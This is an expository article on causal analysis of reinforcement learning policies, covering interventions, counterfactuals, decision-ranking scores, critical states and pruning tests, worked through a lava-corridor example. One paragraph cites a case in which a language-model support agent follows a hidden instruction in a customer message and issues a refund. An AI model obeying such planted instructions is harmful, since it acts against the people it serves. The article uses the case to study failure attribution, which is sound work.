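# Causal analysis of reinforcement learning policies: ranking and explaining them by intervention

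## Policies, interventions and three kinds of causal question

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The rule is usually a neural network, and people can rarely work out why the agent took a particular action by reading the network's parameters. Causal analysis instead experiments on the policy. An analyst changes an action, a feature of the surroundings or a part of the network, lets the agent continue, and compares the result with what happens without the change.

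*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or one action in one situation. Interventions can help with any of these, but the same experiment can provide good evidence for one question and poor evidence for a related one, so it helps to define the terms first.

### The decision process and its quantities

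An agent's task is standardly described as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. If the agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable, and the policy chooses actions based on the history of observations.

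A policy π may be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or stochastic, with a probability π(a | s) for each action. One episode of states, actions and rewards is a run (papers also write trajectory, path or execution). The return from step t onward is the sum of the later rewards, shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. With γ = 1 there is no discounting.

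Two averages of the return do most of the work in what follows. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy makes every choice. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]  and  Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

For example, suppose an agent walks down a corridor and makes three decisions, each between "forward" and "sideways". It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the end and nothing if it falls into lava, which ends the run. The first and third choices don't affect the outcome. At the second, beside the lava, the agent avoids the lava with probability 0.9 if it goes forward and 0.1 if it goes sideways. Under the trained policy, the agent always goes forward, and there is no discounting.

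At the second decision, the Q-value is 0.9 for forward and 0.1 for sideways. At the first, both actions have a Q-value of 0.9 because the lava still lies ahead. At the third, both have a Q-value of 1 because the agent is already past the danger. The third state has the highest value of the three even though the choice made there makes no difference, so a state's value does not measure the importance of the decision made there.

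### From random draws to equations

Transition probabilities give how often each outcome occurs but not how any one outcome came about, which matters for questions about a particular run. A structural causal model adds this information. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) defines it as a model with observed variables (here states, actions and rewards), unobserved noise variables with a probability distribution over them, and one equation for each observed variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and its noise. All the randomness comes from the noise, so once the noise values are fixed, the equations determine every observed variable.

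Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, showed that any partially observable decision process under a given policy can take this form. When the agent sees the full state, two equations per step are enough to produce the states and actions:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)  and  Aₜ = g(Sₜ, Wₜ)

Here Uₜ is the environment's randomness and Wₜ is the policy's own randomness, which drops out if the policy is deterministic. For a finite set of outcomes, we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose lengths are the outcomes' probabilities, draw U uniformly from the interval, and take the outcome whose piece contains U. For a yes-or-no outcome, Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give a threshold equation that fits the corridor well. The agent gets past the lava if U ≤ p(a), where p(forward) = 0.9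 and p(sideways) = 0.1. Because the equation uses the same draw of U for both actions, it assumes that any draw that lets the agent past when it moves sideways would also let it past when it moves forward.

When the agent and environment are computer programs, the rewriting is close to how they already run. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator in which a single random seed feeds the functions that compute the state of the world, the observation, the agent's memory and the action. Given the seed, a run is deterministic. The simulator can therefore rewind a run to any step and give it a new seed or change something midway, producing a new run that branches from the original.

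An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. For example, do(A₂ = sideways) replaces the policy's equation for the second action with the constant "sideways". The replacement can also be a whole policy. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) write do(π) for replacing whatever rule was producing the actions with policy π, so running a different policy in the same environment is also an intervention.

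### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal questions come in three kinds, which Bareinboim and colleagues label seeing, doing and imagining. Association questions are about what we can infer from one observation about another. Intervention questions are about what will happen if somebody sets a variable from outside. Their example for a car is whether braking hard will avoid an accident. Counterfactual questions are about something that has already happened, such as whether the hard braking prevented an accident.

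Suppose a log of corridor runs contains equal numbers from the trained policy and from a poor one that moves sideways at every step.

| Kind | Question about the corridor | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Of the logged runs that began with sideways, what share reached the end? | 0.1 |
| Intervention | If an analyst forces the trained policy to begin with sideways, how often will it reach the end? | 0.9 |
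| Counterfactual | In this run the agent went forward beside the lava and got through. Would it have got through by going sideways? | about 0.11 |

The first two answers differ even though both concern the first decision, where the choice makes no difference. In the log, a sideways first step suggests that the agent was following the clumsy policy, under which it usually dies one step later. When the first step is forced, it no longer indicates which policy the agent is following.

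The same gap can appear within a single policy if something hidden influences both the action and the result. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a shop whose manager decides each day whether to restock, where unrecorded stocking errors affect both the decision and that day's profit. On days when the log shows an empty store and no order, the average profit is 0.1. If a program free of those errors withholds the order on days when the store is empty, the average is 0.82. An agent in a simulator is easier to analyze because its action usually depends only on what it observes and its own independent noise. In that case, the two averages agree once the analyst holds all of the policy's inputs fixed, but this agreement isn't guaranteed for logs of human decisions.

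Answering the third question takes three steps, for which the usual names are abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the noise. The agent went forward and survived, so U was at most 0.9. Every value from 0 to 0.9 remains equally likely.
2. Change the variable. Replace the second action with sideways.
3. Recompute. Sideways succeeds only if U ≤ 0.1, and that has probability 0.1/0.9, or one ninth.

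*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) uses these steps to distinguish the three kinds of question. A question is about association if the second step is empty, and about intervention if the first step is empty but the second is not.

The inference can change the answer a great deal. If the agent went forward and fell into the lava, U must have been above 0.9, so sideways would have failed too. If the clumsy policy went sideways and fell, U was above 0.1, and forward would have succeeded with probability 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Buesing and colleagues prove that counterfactual answers, averaged over observed runs, equal the interventional probability. In the corridor, nine tenths of forward runs succeed, and in those sideways would have succeeded with probability 1/9. In the tenth that fail, sideways would have failed too, so the average is 0.1, the success rate of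 sideways. We therefore need to infer the noise in an individual run to judge what would have happened in that run, but not to forecast future runs.

Such a verdict also requires more than the decision process. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, point out that transition probabilities are enough to predict future states and design policies, but not to determine what would have happened in a given run under another action. The one ninth came from the threshold equation, and other equations with the same two success rates can give different answers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, states that the three steps define what a counterfactual is within a model, and that the answer depends strongly on how the noise enters that model.

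With a simulator, the analyst can reuse the original noise directly instead of inferring it. Running the changed episode with a fresh seed answers an intervention question, and running it with the original noise answers a counterfactual one, at least for the equations the simulator implements. Reusing the noise can require more than restoring a saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where software tools fail at random. They restored identical snapshots into processes with the same seed as the original run, but the continuations still departed from that run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the program's position in its stream of random numbers. When they restored that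 position too, every continuation matched the original run.

### What "ranking" can mean

Researchers speak of ranking for three different operations on policies.

One kind of causal question is which decisions within a single policy matter most. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, conjecture that only a few of the decisions in a run do better than a simple default action would. They rank states by how much following the policy there, instead of taking the default action, matters for a success condition that the user picks. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, score a decision by the difference in expected return between the policy's action and a random one. Despite the title, they also rank decisions, not policies. In the corridor, both methods should rank the second decision first and the other two tied for last.

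Ranking whole policies is a separate task, usually done by expected return. Oberst and Sontag liken the difference in expected reward between a proposed policy and the observed one to an average treatment effect in medicine, with the policy as the treatment. In the shop example of Bareinboim and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.9, the manager's rule has a value of 1 and the automated replacement a value of 8.2. These values are enough to choose between the rules, but they don't identify which of the manager's decisions cost the shop money.

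The third operation starts from a failed run and ranks its steps by how much each is to blame for the failure. Much of the recent work concerns agents built on language models, which reason in text and call software tools. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the money and writes a polite confirmation. The payment step only carries out the decision made in the step before, even though it is the most obvious one to blame. *CausalFlow* (2026) tests several proposed replacements for a step, re-executing everything after it each time. The step scores 1 if at least one replacement turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. This score divides the steps into two groups but doesn't rank them within each group.

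The most important decision in a policy is not necessarily to blame for a failed run, as the corridor shows. If the trained policy goes forward beside the lava and is unlucky, the second decision is still the most important one in the policy. But under the threshold equation, no other choice at any step would have saved this run, so no decision is to blame.

### What "counterfactual" can mean

The word "counterfactual" is more confusing because two research traditions use it for nearly opposite tasks. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part did not happen. In causal inference, the researcher chooses the "if" and tries to find the "then", such as what would have happened if the patient had not taken the drug. In explainable AI, the researcher starts with the "then" and looks for an "if" that produces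 it.

The result of that second search is a counterfactual explanation. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes it as a changed input, as similar as possible to the original, for which the model gives a different output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn which details of the application to change. A policy's input is a state and its output is an action, so an explanation in the corridor might be that the policy would have gone sideways if the lava had been straight ahead. The analyst can check this by giving the policy the altered corridor as input and observing which action it chooses, without inferring noise or continuing a run. The explanation doesn't show whether the agent would have survived, because that depends on the environment and the explanation describes only the policy.

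Shmueli and colleagues class counterfactual explanations as correlational rather than causal, because the patterns a trained model has learned need not match how the world works. The warning is fair for claims about the world, but the label understates what the method shows about the policy itself, since feeding a policy an altered input and recording its action is a valid intervention on the policy.

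Within reinforcement learning, "counterfactual explanation" has two meanings. In Gajcin and Dusparic's basic definition, the explanation alters what the agent saw. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the phrase for an alternative series of actions, different from the observed one in at most k places, that would have led the same run to a better outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts the definition from Tsirtsis and colleagues and contrasts it with the work on changed states. It is clearer to keep "counterfactual explanation" for the altered input and to use "counterfactual" alone for a claim about how one observed run would have gone with the same noise.

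Some authors use "counterfactual" even more loosely, for averages over fresh runs. McNamee and Chockler call their method counterfactual reasoning, though their formula subtracts one expected return from another and so answers an intervention question. Shah uses "counterfactual trajectories" for continuations in which the agent decides again from some step onward with new random draws. In the unlucky corridor run, redrawing the second step and the luck after it would succeed nine times in ten. The step would then look like the cause of the failure, even though the policy chooses "forward" again every time and only the luck has changed. Shah acknowledges that isolating a step's direct effect requires the same random numbers in every branch, which is hard to arrange once a language model is reading different text in each branch.

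## Ranking a policy's decisions by replacing its actions

An analyst can test whether a decision matters by replacing the policy's chosen action with a default action, which is simple or random, and measuring how much worse the agent does. For an agent that encounters only 100 different states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets of states in which to substitute the default, too many to test. Pouget and colleagues test randomly chosen sets, while McNamee and Chockler define a score based on replacing one action at a time.

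### Counting passes and failures

Pouget and colleagues adapt spectrum-based fault localisation, a method for finding bugs in programs. The programmer runs a program on many tests and records which statements each test executes and whether the test passes. A statement looks suspicious if failing tests execute it more often than passing tests do.

To apply this to a policy, the analyst chooses the number of runs and four other things:

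- A pass condition. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a run passes if the pole stays up for all 200 steps.
- A default action. The main experiments use "repeat the previous action".
- A mutation rate μ, which is the probability of substituting the default action in any given state. It is 0.4 in CartPole and 0.2 in Atari games and in MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes.
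- A state abstraction, which merges similar states so that each one comes up often enough to count. For Atari games it shrinks the screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels.

When the agent first enters an abstract state during a run, the program mutates that state with probability μ. For the rest of the run, the agent takes the default action in mutated states and follows the policy in all others. At the end, the program marks the run as a pass or a fail. Because the program makes these choices as the run proceeds, it does no work for states that no run reaches.

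If μ is too high, nearly every run fails, and if it is too low, the runs test few states. Pouget and colleagues therefore adjust μ and the pass condition until passes and failures roughly balance. They acknowledge that, as a result, a decision that matters only for scores above the pass mark will look unimportant.

Each state ends up with four counts, taken only over the runs that visited it. KP and KF are the passes and failures in which the agent kept the policy's action, and DP and DF are those in which it took the default. Pouget and colleagues turn the counts into a ranking with four standard formulas from software testing. Two of them, written so that a high score means an important decision, are:

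Ochiai = DF / √((DF + KF)(DF + DP))

Tarantula = [DF/(DF + KF)] / [DF/(DF + KF) + DP/(DP + KP)]

Ochiai is the geometric mean of two shares: the share of failed runs that used the default action in this state, and the share of default-action runs that failed. Suppose an analyst makes 1,000 runs in the lava corridor with μ = 0.2, "sideways" as the default action, and reaching the end as the pass condition. The expected counts are:

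| Decision | KP | KF | DP | DF | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 592 | 208 | 148 | 52 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Beside the lava | 720 | 80 | 20 | 180 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Last | 592 | 0 | 148 | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

At the decision beside the lava, 180 of the 260 failed runs used the default action, and 180 of the 200 runs that used the default action failed. The Ochiai score is therefore √(0.69 × 0.90), or 0.79. No failed run reaches the last decision, so its scores are undefined and the program has to assign them a value, most naturally zero.

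The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these formulas. Pouget and colleagues write that a decision matters less where the default action is a very good option. Yet they print the software formulas with the policy's own action as the executed statement, which gives high scores where that action accompanies failure. In the corridor, this version would give the harmless first decision 0.46 and the lava decision 0.18. The versions above use the default action as the executed statement instead. This choice matches the stated aim and fits the published results, in which CartPole decisions score highest when the pole is close to falling.

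Pouget and colleagues also used the ranking to examine a weaker CartPole policy. They had stopped its training early, and it scored 97 instead of 200. It chose the same action as the good policy in about 64% of all states but in 80% of the top-ranked tenth. They suggest that a policy learns to get the most important decisions right first. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of policies in one simple task.

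### The expected loss from a random action

McNamee and Chockler replace the pass mark with the return itself. For an action a that the policy takes in state s at step t, they define

C(s, a) = V(s₀; a at step t) − E[V(s₀; a′ at step t)]

Both terms are expected returns from the starting state s₀ for an agent that follows the policy at every other step. In the second term, a′ is a random action. In the corridor, a random action beside the lava is equally likely to be forward or sideways, which gives an expected return of 0.5. The policy's action gives 0.9, so C is 0.4. For the first and last decisions, both actions give the same return, so the scores for the three decisions are (0, 0.4, 0).

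McNamee and Chockler take the formula no further, but it simplifies. The agent behaves identically before step t in both terms, so the earlier rewards cancel, leaving the return from step t onward multiplied by γᵗ. If the run up to that point is deterministic, the agent is certain to be in s, and

C(s, a) = γᵗ × [Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) over all actions a′]

So C is a discounted gap between Q-values. If the run up to step t is random, the agent could be in any of several states at that step. The formula replaces the action in whichever state the agent has reached, so C averages the gap over those states. To score s alone, the analyst has to keep only the runs that reach s at step t.

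McNamee and Chockler introduce C with a definition from David Hume and David Lewis, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. That definition concerns particular events, whereas C averages the effect of an intervention over many runs. Under the corridor's threshold equation, a random replacement would reduce the probability of success by 4/9 in a run that got past the lava and by 0 in a run that fell in. C is the weighted average of these two effects, 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.4, which is not the effect in either kind of run. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, more accurately describe the 2021 ranking as using an average treatment effect.

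Because McNamee and Chockler discount from the start of the run, C gives more weight to early decisions. With γ = 0.9, a decision 20 steps in scores about 12% as much as one with the same Q-value gap at the start. The random action can also be the same as the policy's, which is why the lava decision scores 0.4 when the two actions' Q-values differ by 0.8. C can also be negative. If a policy went sideways beside the lava, C would be 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the most consequential decision in the corridor would rank last. Someone looking for a policy's mistakes should therefore read a ranking by C from the bottom.

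Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define a closely related measure called true criticality. It is the expected loss from taking n random actions in a row starting at step t, discounted from t instead of from the start. With n = 1 it equals C without the factor γᵗ, at least when the state at step t is fixed. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave a short first version of the idea.

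Their procedure shows what it takes to measure such a quantity:

1. Run the policy to step t and save the simulator's state.
2. Let the policy continue, and record the discounted reward.
3. Restore the saved state, take n random actions, hand control back to the policy, and record the reward again.
4. Repeat the third step until the average is precise enough, and subtract it from the reward in the second.

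Each trial can stop early because discounting shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a cut-off after 459 steps keeps the expected error below 1% if rewards are spread evenly over time. If the simulator can't save its state but is deterministic, the analyst can replay the run's actions from the beginning. If the environment is random, the second step needs repeating as well, and the procedure doesn't work without a way to save states.

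The choice of n changes the ranking. With n = 2 in the corridor, randomising from the first decision also randomises the lava decision, so the first decision also scores 0.4. In the Atari game Beamrider, Grushin and colleagues found that one random action usually has very little effect, but 16 in a row are usually enough to hurt the agent. Ranking by single replacements can therefore give mostly small scores even during a dangerous stretch of play.

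### Random mutation is already an experiment

McNamee and Chockler call the fault-localisation ranking "non-causal", which is a fair label for software. Whether a statement runs depends on the test's input and the code before it, so a harmless statement that always runs alongside a bug ranks as high as the bug.

It does not fit the method for policies, though neither paper mentions this. The program decides at random whether to mutate a state, and does so only after the agent has reached it. Nothing earlier in the run can influence the choice, so up to that moment the runs that take the default action differ only by chance from those that keep the policy's action. This is a randomised experiment, like a drug trial that assigns patients by coin toss. Counting only the runs that reached the state introduces no bias, because the agent reaches it before the program makes the random choice.

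The difference in pass rates between the two groups therefore estimates a causal effect. In the corridor, this difference is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for the decision beside the lava, 0.74 − 0.74 = 0 for the first decision, and 1 − 1 = 0 for the last.

This effect differs from C, which replaces the action at one step of an otherwise normal run. The mutated runs replace it on every visit to the state, and an agent in CartPole may revisit the same abstract state many times in 200 steps. In every other state, the agent takes the default action with probability μ, both before and after it reaches the state being tested. The experiment therefore estimates how much the decision matters to an agent that is already making frequent substitutions. A decision whose replacement does harm only if some other decision also goes wrong would have a C of zero but a positive effect here. As μ shrinks, the agent's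 behavior in other states approaches the original policy, but the analyst needs more runs to collect enough mutations.

McNamee and Chockler write that they follow a similar procedure, replacing only the fault-localisation scores with C. If they estimate C from the same kind of mutated runs, their estimates also describe the partly randomised agent and match the formula only where the other substitutions make no difference.

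The weak point of the fault-localisation ranking is how it converts the counts into scores. In the corridor, the first and last decisions both have zero effect and should tie, but Ochiai gives the first 0.23. For a decision with no effect, the Ochiai score equals √(μ × failure rate), where the failure rate is measured over runs that visit the state. Decisions with no effect therefore rank higher in states where runs fail more often. Tarantula reflects the effect better, since its score exceeds 0.5 only if the default action lowers the pass rate. An analyst who wants the causal effect can subtract the two pass rates, which needs no extra runs.

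### Critical states

Older work looks for "critical states", where the choice of action matters a lot, without replacing any actions. It uses quantities that training has already produced, usually the policy's action probabilities or a network's Q-value estimates.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposes two such scores. One is the best Q-value in a state minus the average over all actions. The other is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is zero if the policy always picks the same action in that state and highest if it picks uniformly at random. A state counts as critical if the Q-value gap is large or the entropy is low.

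If a policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value and the Q-values are accurate, the Q-value score equals C apart from the factor γᵗ. The "causal" ranking of 2021 is therefore very close to the critical-state score of 2018. The two differ when the policy makes a mistake. For the policy that goes sideways beside the lava, C is −0.4 but the critical-state score is still 0.4, because that score depends on the best available action and not on the one the policy picks.

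The entropy score depends on how the policy was trained. Huang and colleagues point out that ordinary training may produce a nearly deterministic policy, which would make every state count as critical. They used a training method that also rewards randomness, so that the policy acts randomly where the choice makes little difference. Even then they found the Q-value score more reliable, because a policy can exploit features of its environment to raise its entropy. For example, some environments clip extreme commands to a limit, so a policy can have high entropy even though the many different commands it gives all have the same effect. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, nevertheless use low entropy as one criterion for where in a run to start an alternative course of action.

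Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, measure the spread of the Q-values instead. They define a state's importance as the amount by which fixing the action reduces the variance of the return:

Importance(s) = Var[return | s] − average over a of Var[return | s, a] = Var over a of Q(s, a)

The average treats all actions as equally likely. In a maze of 121 cells, divided by a column of cliffs with a single gap, the score was highest in the gap. In the game Breakout, states were critical when the agent had to move the paddle towards the ball, but no longer once the agent was certain to hit the ball.

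For each action in a state, Pranger and colleagues compute the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could still achieve afterwards. They then rank states by the gap between the best and worst actions. This worst-case measure makes sense because the ranking is used to decide where to test a policy, but computing it requires a full model of the environment. The first ranking doesn't depend on the policy being tested, since it covers every way an agent could behave. They then look up what the policy does in the top-ranked states, fix those actions in the model, and rank again. If the policy acts unsafely in a state, the states leading to it rise in the next ranking.

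These measures can disagree even with perfect Q-values. Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a Q-value of 0 or 1. The best value exceeds the average by 0.9 if only one action is good, but by only 0.1 if one action is bad and the rest are good. In both cases, the variance is 0.09 and the largest gap is 1. Best-minus-average suits somebody worried about careless errors, because it is large when most alternatives are bad, while the largest gap suits somebody worried about the single worst error.

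*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Huang and colleagues. It studies language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each state, it draws several actions from the agent's own policy, lets the agent finish after each one by always choosing its most likely output, and takes the standard deviation of the final reward. Across 294 states from 70 tasks, redrawing the action had almost no effect in more than half of the states, while about a tenth had a standard deviation above 0.4. The critical states had clearly higher entropy than the rest, so *CARL* uses high entropy as an easily computed sign that a state is critical.

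The two findings are compatible because the replacement actions are drawn from different distributions. Huang and colleagues compare the best action with a uniformly random one, which can be disastrous even if the policy would never choose it. Shen and colleagues redraw the action from the policy itself. A policy that is certain of its action draws the same one each time, so its score is zero however bad the alternatives are. Part of the link between entropy and criticality in their data therefore follows from the definition. Their measure suits their purpose of focusing training on steps where the agent is still uncertain and its choice affects the outcome, but it would be a poor way to find steps where a mistake by a confident agent would do serious harm.

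The corridor shows how far the measures diverge for a policy that always goes forward:

| Measure | First decision | Beside the lava | Last decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, or true criticality with one random action | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| True criticality with two random actions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Best minus average Q-value | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Variance of Q-values | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Largest gap between two actions | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
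| Policy entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread from redrawing the policy's own action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues treat low entropy as the sign of a critical state, so all three decisions count as critical based on the entropy row. None of them is critical based on the last row, which excludes the environment's randomness.

In practice the Q-values come from a trained network and can be wrong. Grushin and colleagues compared quick-to-compute scores of this kind with true criticality and found a weak, noisy relationship. In Pong, one agent's network seemed to underestimate the importance of a band of situations. They still got useful warnings by calibrating the score against simulations and using it to estimate a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. In Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses fell within the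 5% of moments with the smallest margins.

### Replacing groups of actions, or shifting them slightly

Some recent studies intervene on many actions at once. *Prism* (2026) sorts the states of a Go-playing policy into clusters, which it calls concepts, and replaces the policy's moves in one cluster with random legal moves. The unaltered policy won every game against the program GnuGo. Randomising its moves in one cluster, which covered 15.4% of states, cut the win rate to 51.8%. Randomising the most common cluster, with 33% of states, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points, so a cluster's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. The clusters are not very stable, because clusterings from different random seeds had an agreement of only 0.21, where 1 means identical and 0 means chance. The ranking is therefore specific to one way of dividing up the game. Levin and Chockler (2024),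 in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, also rank groups of states, because they expect single-state scores to miss decisions that matter only in combination.

For a robot whose actions are continuous, such as forces, a completely random action may be too large a change to be useful. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) instead adds a small, normally distributed random shift to every action in a run and records the return. From many such runs, it learns which aspects of the states and actions most influence the return. Because the shifts are random, this is also an experiment, but it measures how sensitive the return is to small changes in what the policy already does. If an action is safe within a wide range and catastrophic outside it, small shifts may never reveal the danger.

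### The default action is part of the question

An importance score always compares the policy's action with a default action, and changing the default can reverse the result. Suppose the agent enters the corridor already moving forward. The lava decision has an effect of 0.8 if the default is "sideways" and 0.4 if it is a random action. If the default is "repeat the previous action", the effect is zero, because the agent keeps moving forward, as it does under the policy. All three numbers are correct, and the zero means only that the agent needs no new decision to get past the lava.

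The choice of replacement action also affects published rankings. In a MiniGrid maze, Pouget and colleagues found that decisions were more important where the agent had to turn than where it walked in a straight line. Their default action was to repeat the previous one, so on a straight stretch the substitution usually changes nothing. Their ranking therefore shows where the agent has to change its action, but not whether a wrong turn on a straight stretch would be harmless.

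The choice of default action also affects which states the state abstraction can merge. In CartPole, Pouget and colleagues merge each state with its mirror image, so a pole leaning left is treated the same as one leaning right. They note that this would fail if the default action were "move right". That action rescues the pole on one side and topples it on the other, so averaging over the merged states would hide both effects.

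Pouget and colleagues repeated their experiments with random actions as the default, and reported that the choice of default did not affect their conclusions. In most games the difference was small. In Pong, however, a pruned policy had to follow the original policy on 96% of steps to recover 90% of its performance, compared with 42% when the default was to repeat the previous action. In Phoenix the figure fell from 97% to 71%. These differences combine a change in the ranking with a change in how well the agent performs on the default alone, and the two effects can't be separated from these figures. Still, they show that the number of decisions a policy "needs" depends on the default.

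A random default action is convenient because it requires no knowledge of the task, but it may be something no sensible agent would do. On a motorway, a random steering command could make almost every moment look critical. Pouget and colleagues suggest that somebody testing a car might use "continue driving forwards" as the default and "was there a crash?" as the outcome. This would rank decisions by how much they affected whether the car crashed, compared with driving straight on. They also allow the default to be a second policy. If it were the previous version of a driving policy, the procedure would rank the situations in which the new version's choices make the most difference to safety.

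## Testing the rankings by removing low-ranked decisions

A ranking of decisions is hard to check because there is usually no correct ranking to compare it with. Pouget and colleagues, and McNamee and Chockler, both think an exact ranking can't be obtained except for very simple policies. There are too many states, chance affects the results, and the effect of one decision depends on the others.

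Partial checks are possible. The method of Pranger and colleagues gives exact scores when a full model of the environment is available, but these scores don't measure the loss from replacing a particular policy's action with a default one. Grushin and colleagues estimate such a loss through repeated simulations, one time step at a time. Running these simulations for every state would be slow, but a spot check would be practical. The two ranking papers relied on an indirect test instead.

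### How the pruning test works

The analyst builds a pruned policy, which keeps the original policy's actions in the top-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else, without retraining. The analyst starts with the default action in every state, then restores the original actions in order of rank and records the reward at each stage. If the ranking is good, the reward should recover after few restorations.

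In the lava corridor with "sideways" as the default, an agent that never uses its policy reaches the end 10% of the time. Restoring only the policy's decision beside the lava raises this to 90%, the same as the original policy. A ranking that puts this state first therefore recovers the original performance by restoring one of the three states, while a random order takes two on average.

Pouget and colleagues ran this test in MiniGrid, CartPole and 23 Atari games, with "repeat the previous action" as the default. They looked for the smallest share of states that recovered 90% of the original policy's performance, and compared their fault-localisation ranking with a random ranking. For Atari games they measured performance relative to random play, which counts as 0%. They also recorded how often the pruned policy followed the original one during a run:

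| Environment | States kept, fault localisation | States kept, random ranking | Steps following the policy, fault localisation | Steps following the policy, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| DemonAttack | 20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
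| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |

The ranking does much better than a random order when measured by the share of states in which a pruned policy must keep the original policy's action. The pruned policies recovered 90% of the original performance in 17 of the 23 Atari games, and in 14 of those they kept the original action in half of the states or fewer. A random order needed between 68% and 100% of states in the same 14 games. Pouget and colleagues write that pruned policies often take the default action in 90% of states, but at 90% of the original performance, this is true only in Breakout.

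Their reporting somewhat favors the ranking because, at each point, they show the best result from any of their four formulas, which they could pick only after seeing the results. This can't explain a gap as large as 10% versus 100%, but it makes small differences unreliable.

In Alien, BankHeist, Boxing, ChopperCommand, RoadRunner and YarsRevenge, the pruned policies never recovered 90% of the original performance, even with every ranked state restored. A pruned policy also takes the default action in any state that did not come up during the ranking runs. In Boxing, 75% of the states the agent visited had not come up in those runs, and the pruned policy recovered only 30% of the original performance. These failures therefore reflect too few ranking runs or too fine a division into states, and don't show that the states were ranked in the wrong order. As one remedy, Pouget and colleagues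 suggest following the original policy in unranked states. Performance would then always recover once the analyst had restored every ranked state.

### Counting states and counting steps

In DemonAttack, keeping the policy's decisions in 20% of the states is enough. The agent spends nearly all its time in those states, so the pruned policy still follows the original on 98% of steps during a run. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent could do without four fifths of the decisions it makes.

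A likely reason is that the many random substitutions in the ranking runs push the agent into states it would otherwise rarely reach, and these all count towards the total number of states. Once the pruned policy acts well in the common states, it seldom reaches the others, so it loses little by taking the default action there. The share of states therefore depends partly on how far the agent strayed during the ranking runs.

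In Krull, by contrast, the pruned policy keeps 75% of the ranked states but follows the original policy on only 35% of steps, so the default action is good enough for most of the run.

Pouget and colleagues conjecture that a policy's decisions improve on a simple default at only a few steps in a run. The results support this well in CartPole, Krull and Pong, but in 13 of the 17 Atari games that reached 90%, the pruned policy followed the original on at least 84% of steps. The conjecture could still hold in those games, because the test gives only an upper limit on how many decisions the agent needs. With a better ranking, or one that could drop a decision on some visits to a state and keep it on others, the pruned policy might need fewer.

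The advantage over a random order also shrinks when we count steps. In Phoenix, the random ranking needed slightly fewer steps than fault localisation. In BattleZone, recovering half of the original performance took 76% of steps with fault localisation and 42% with a random order.

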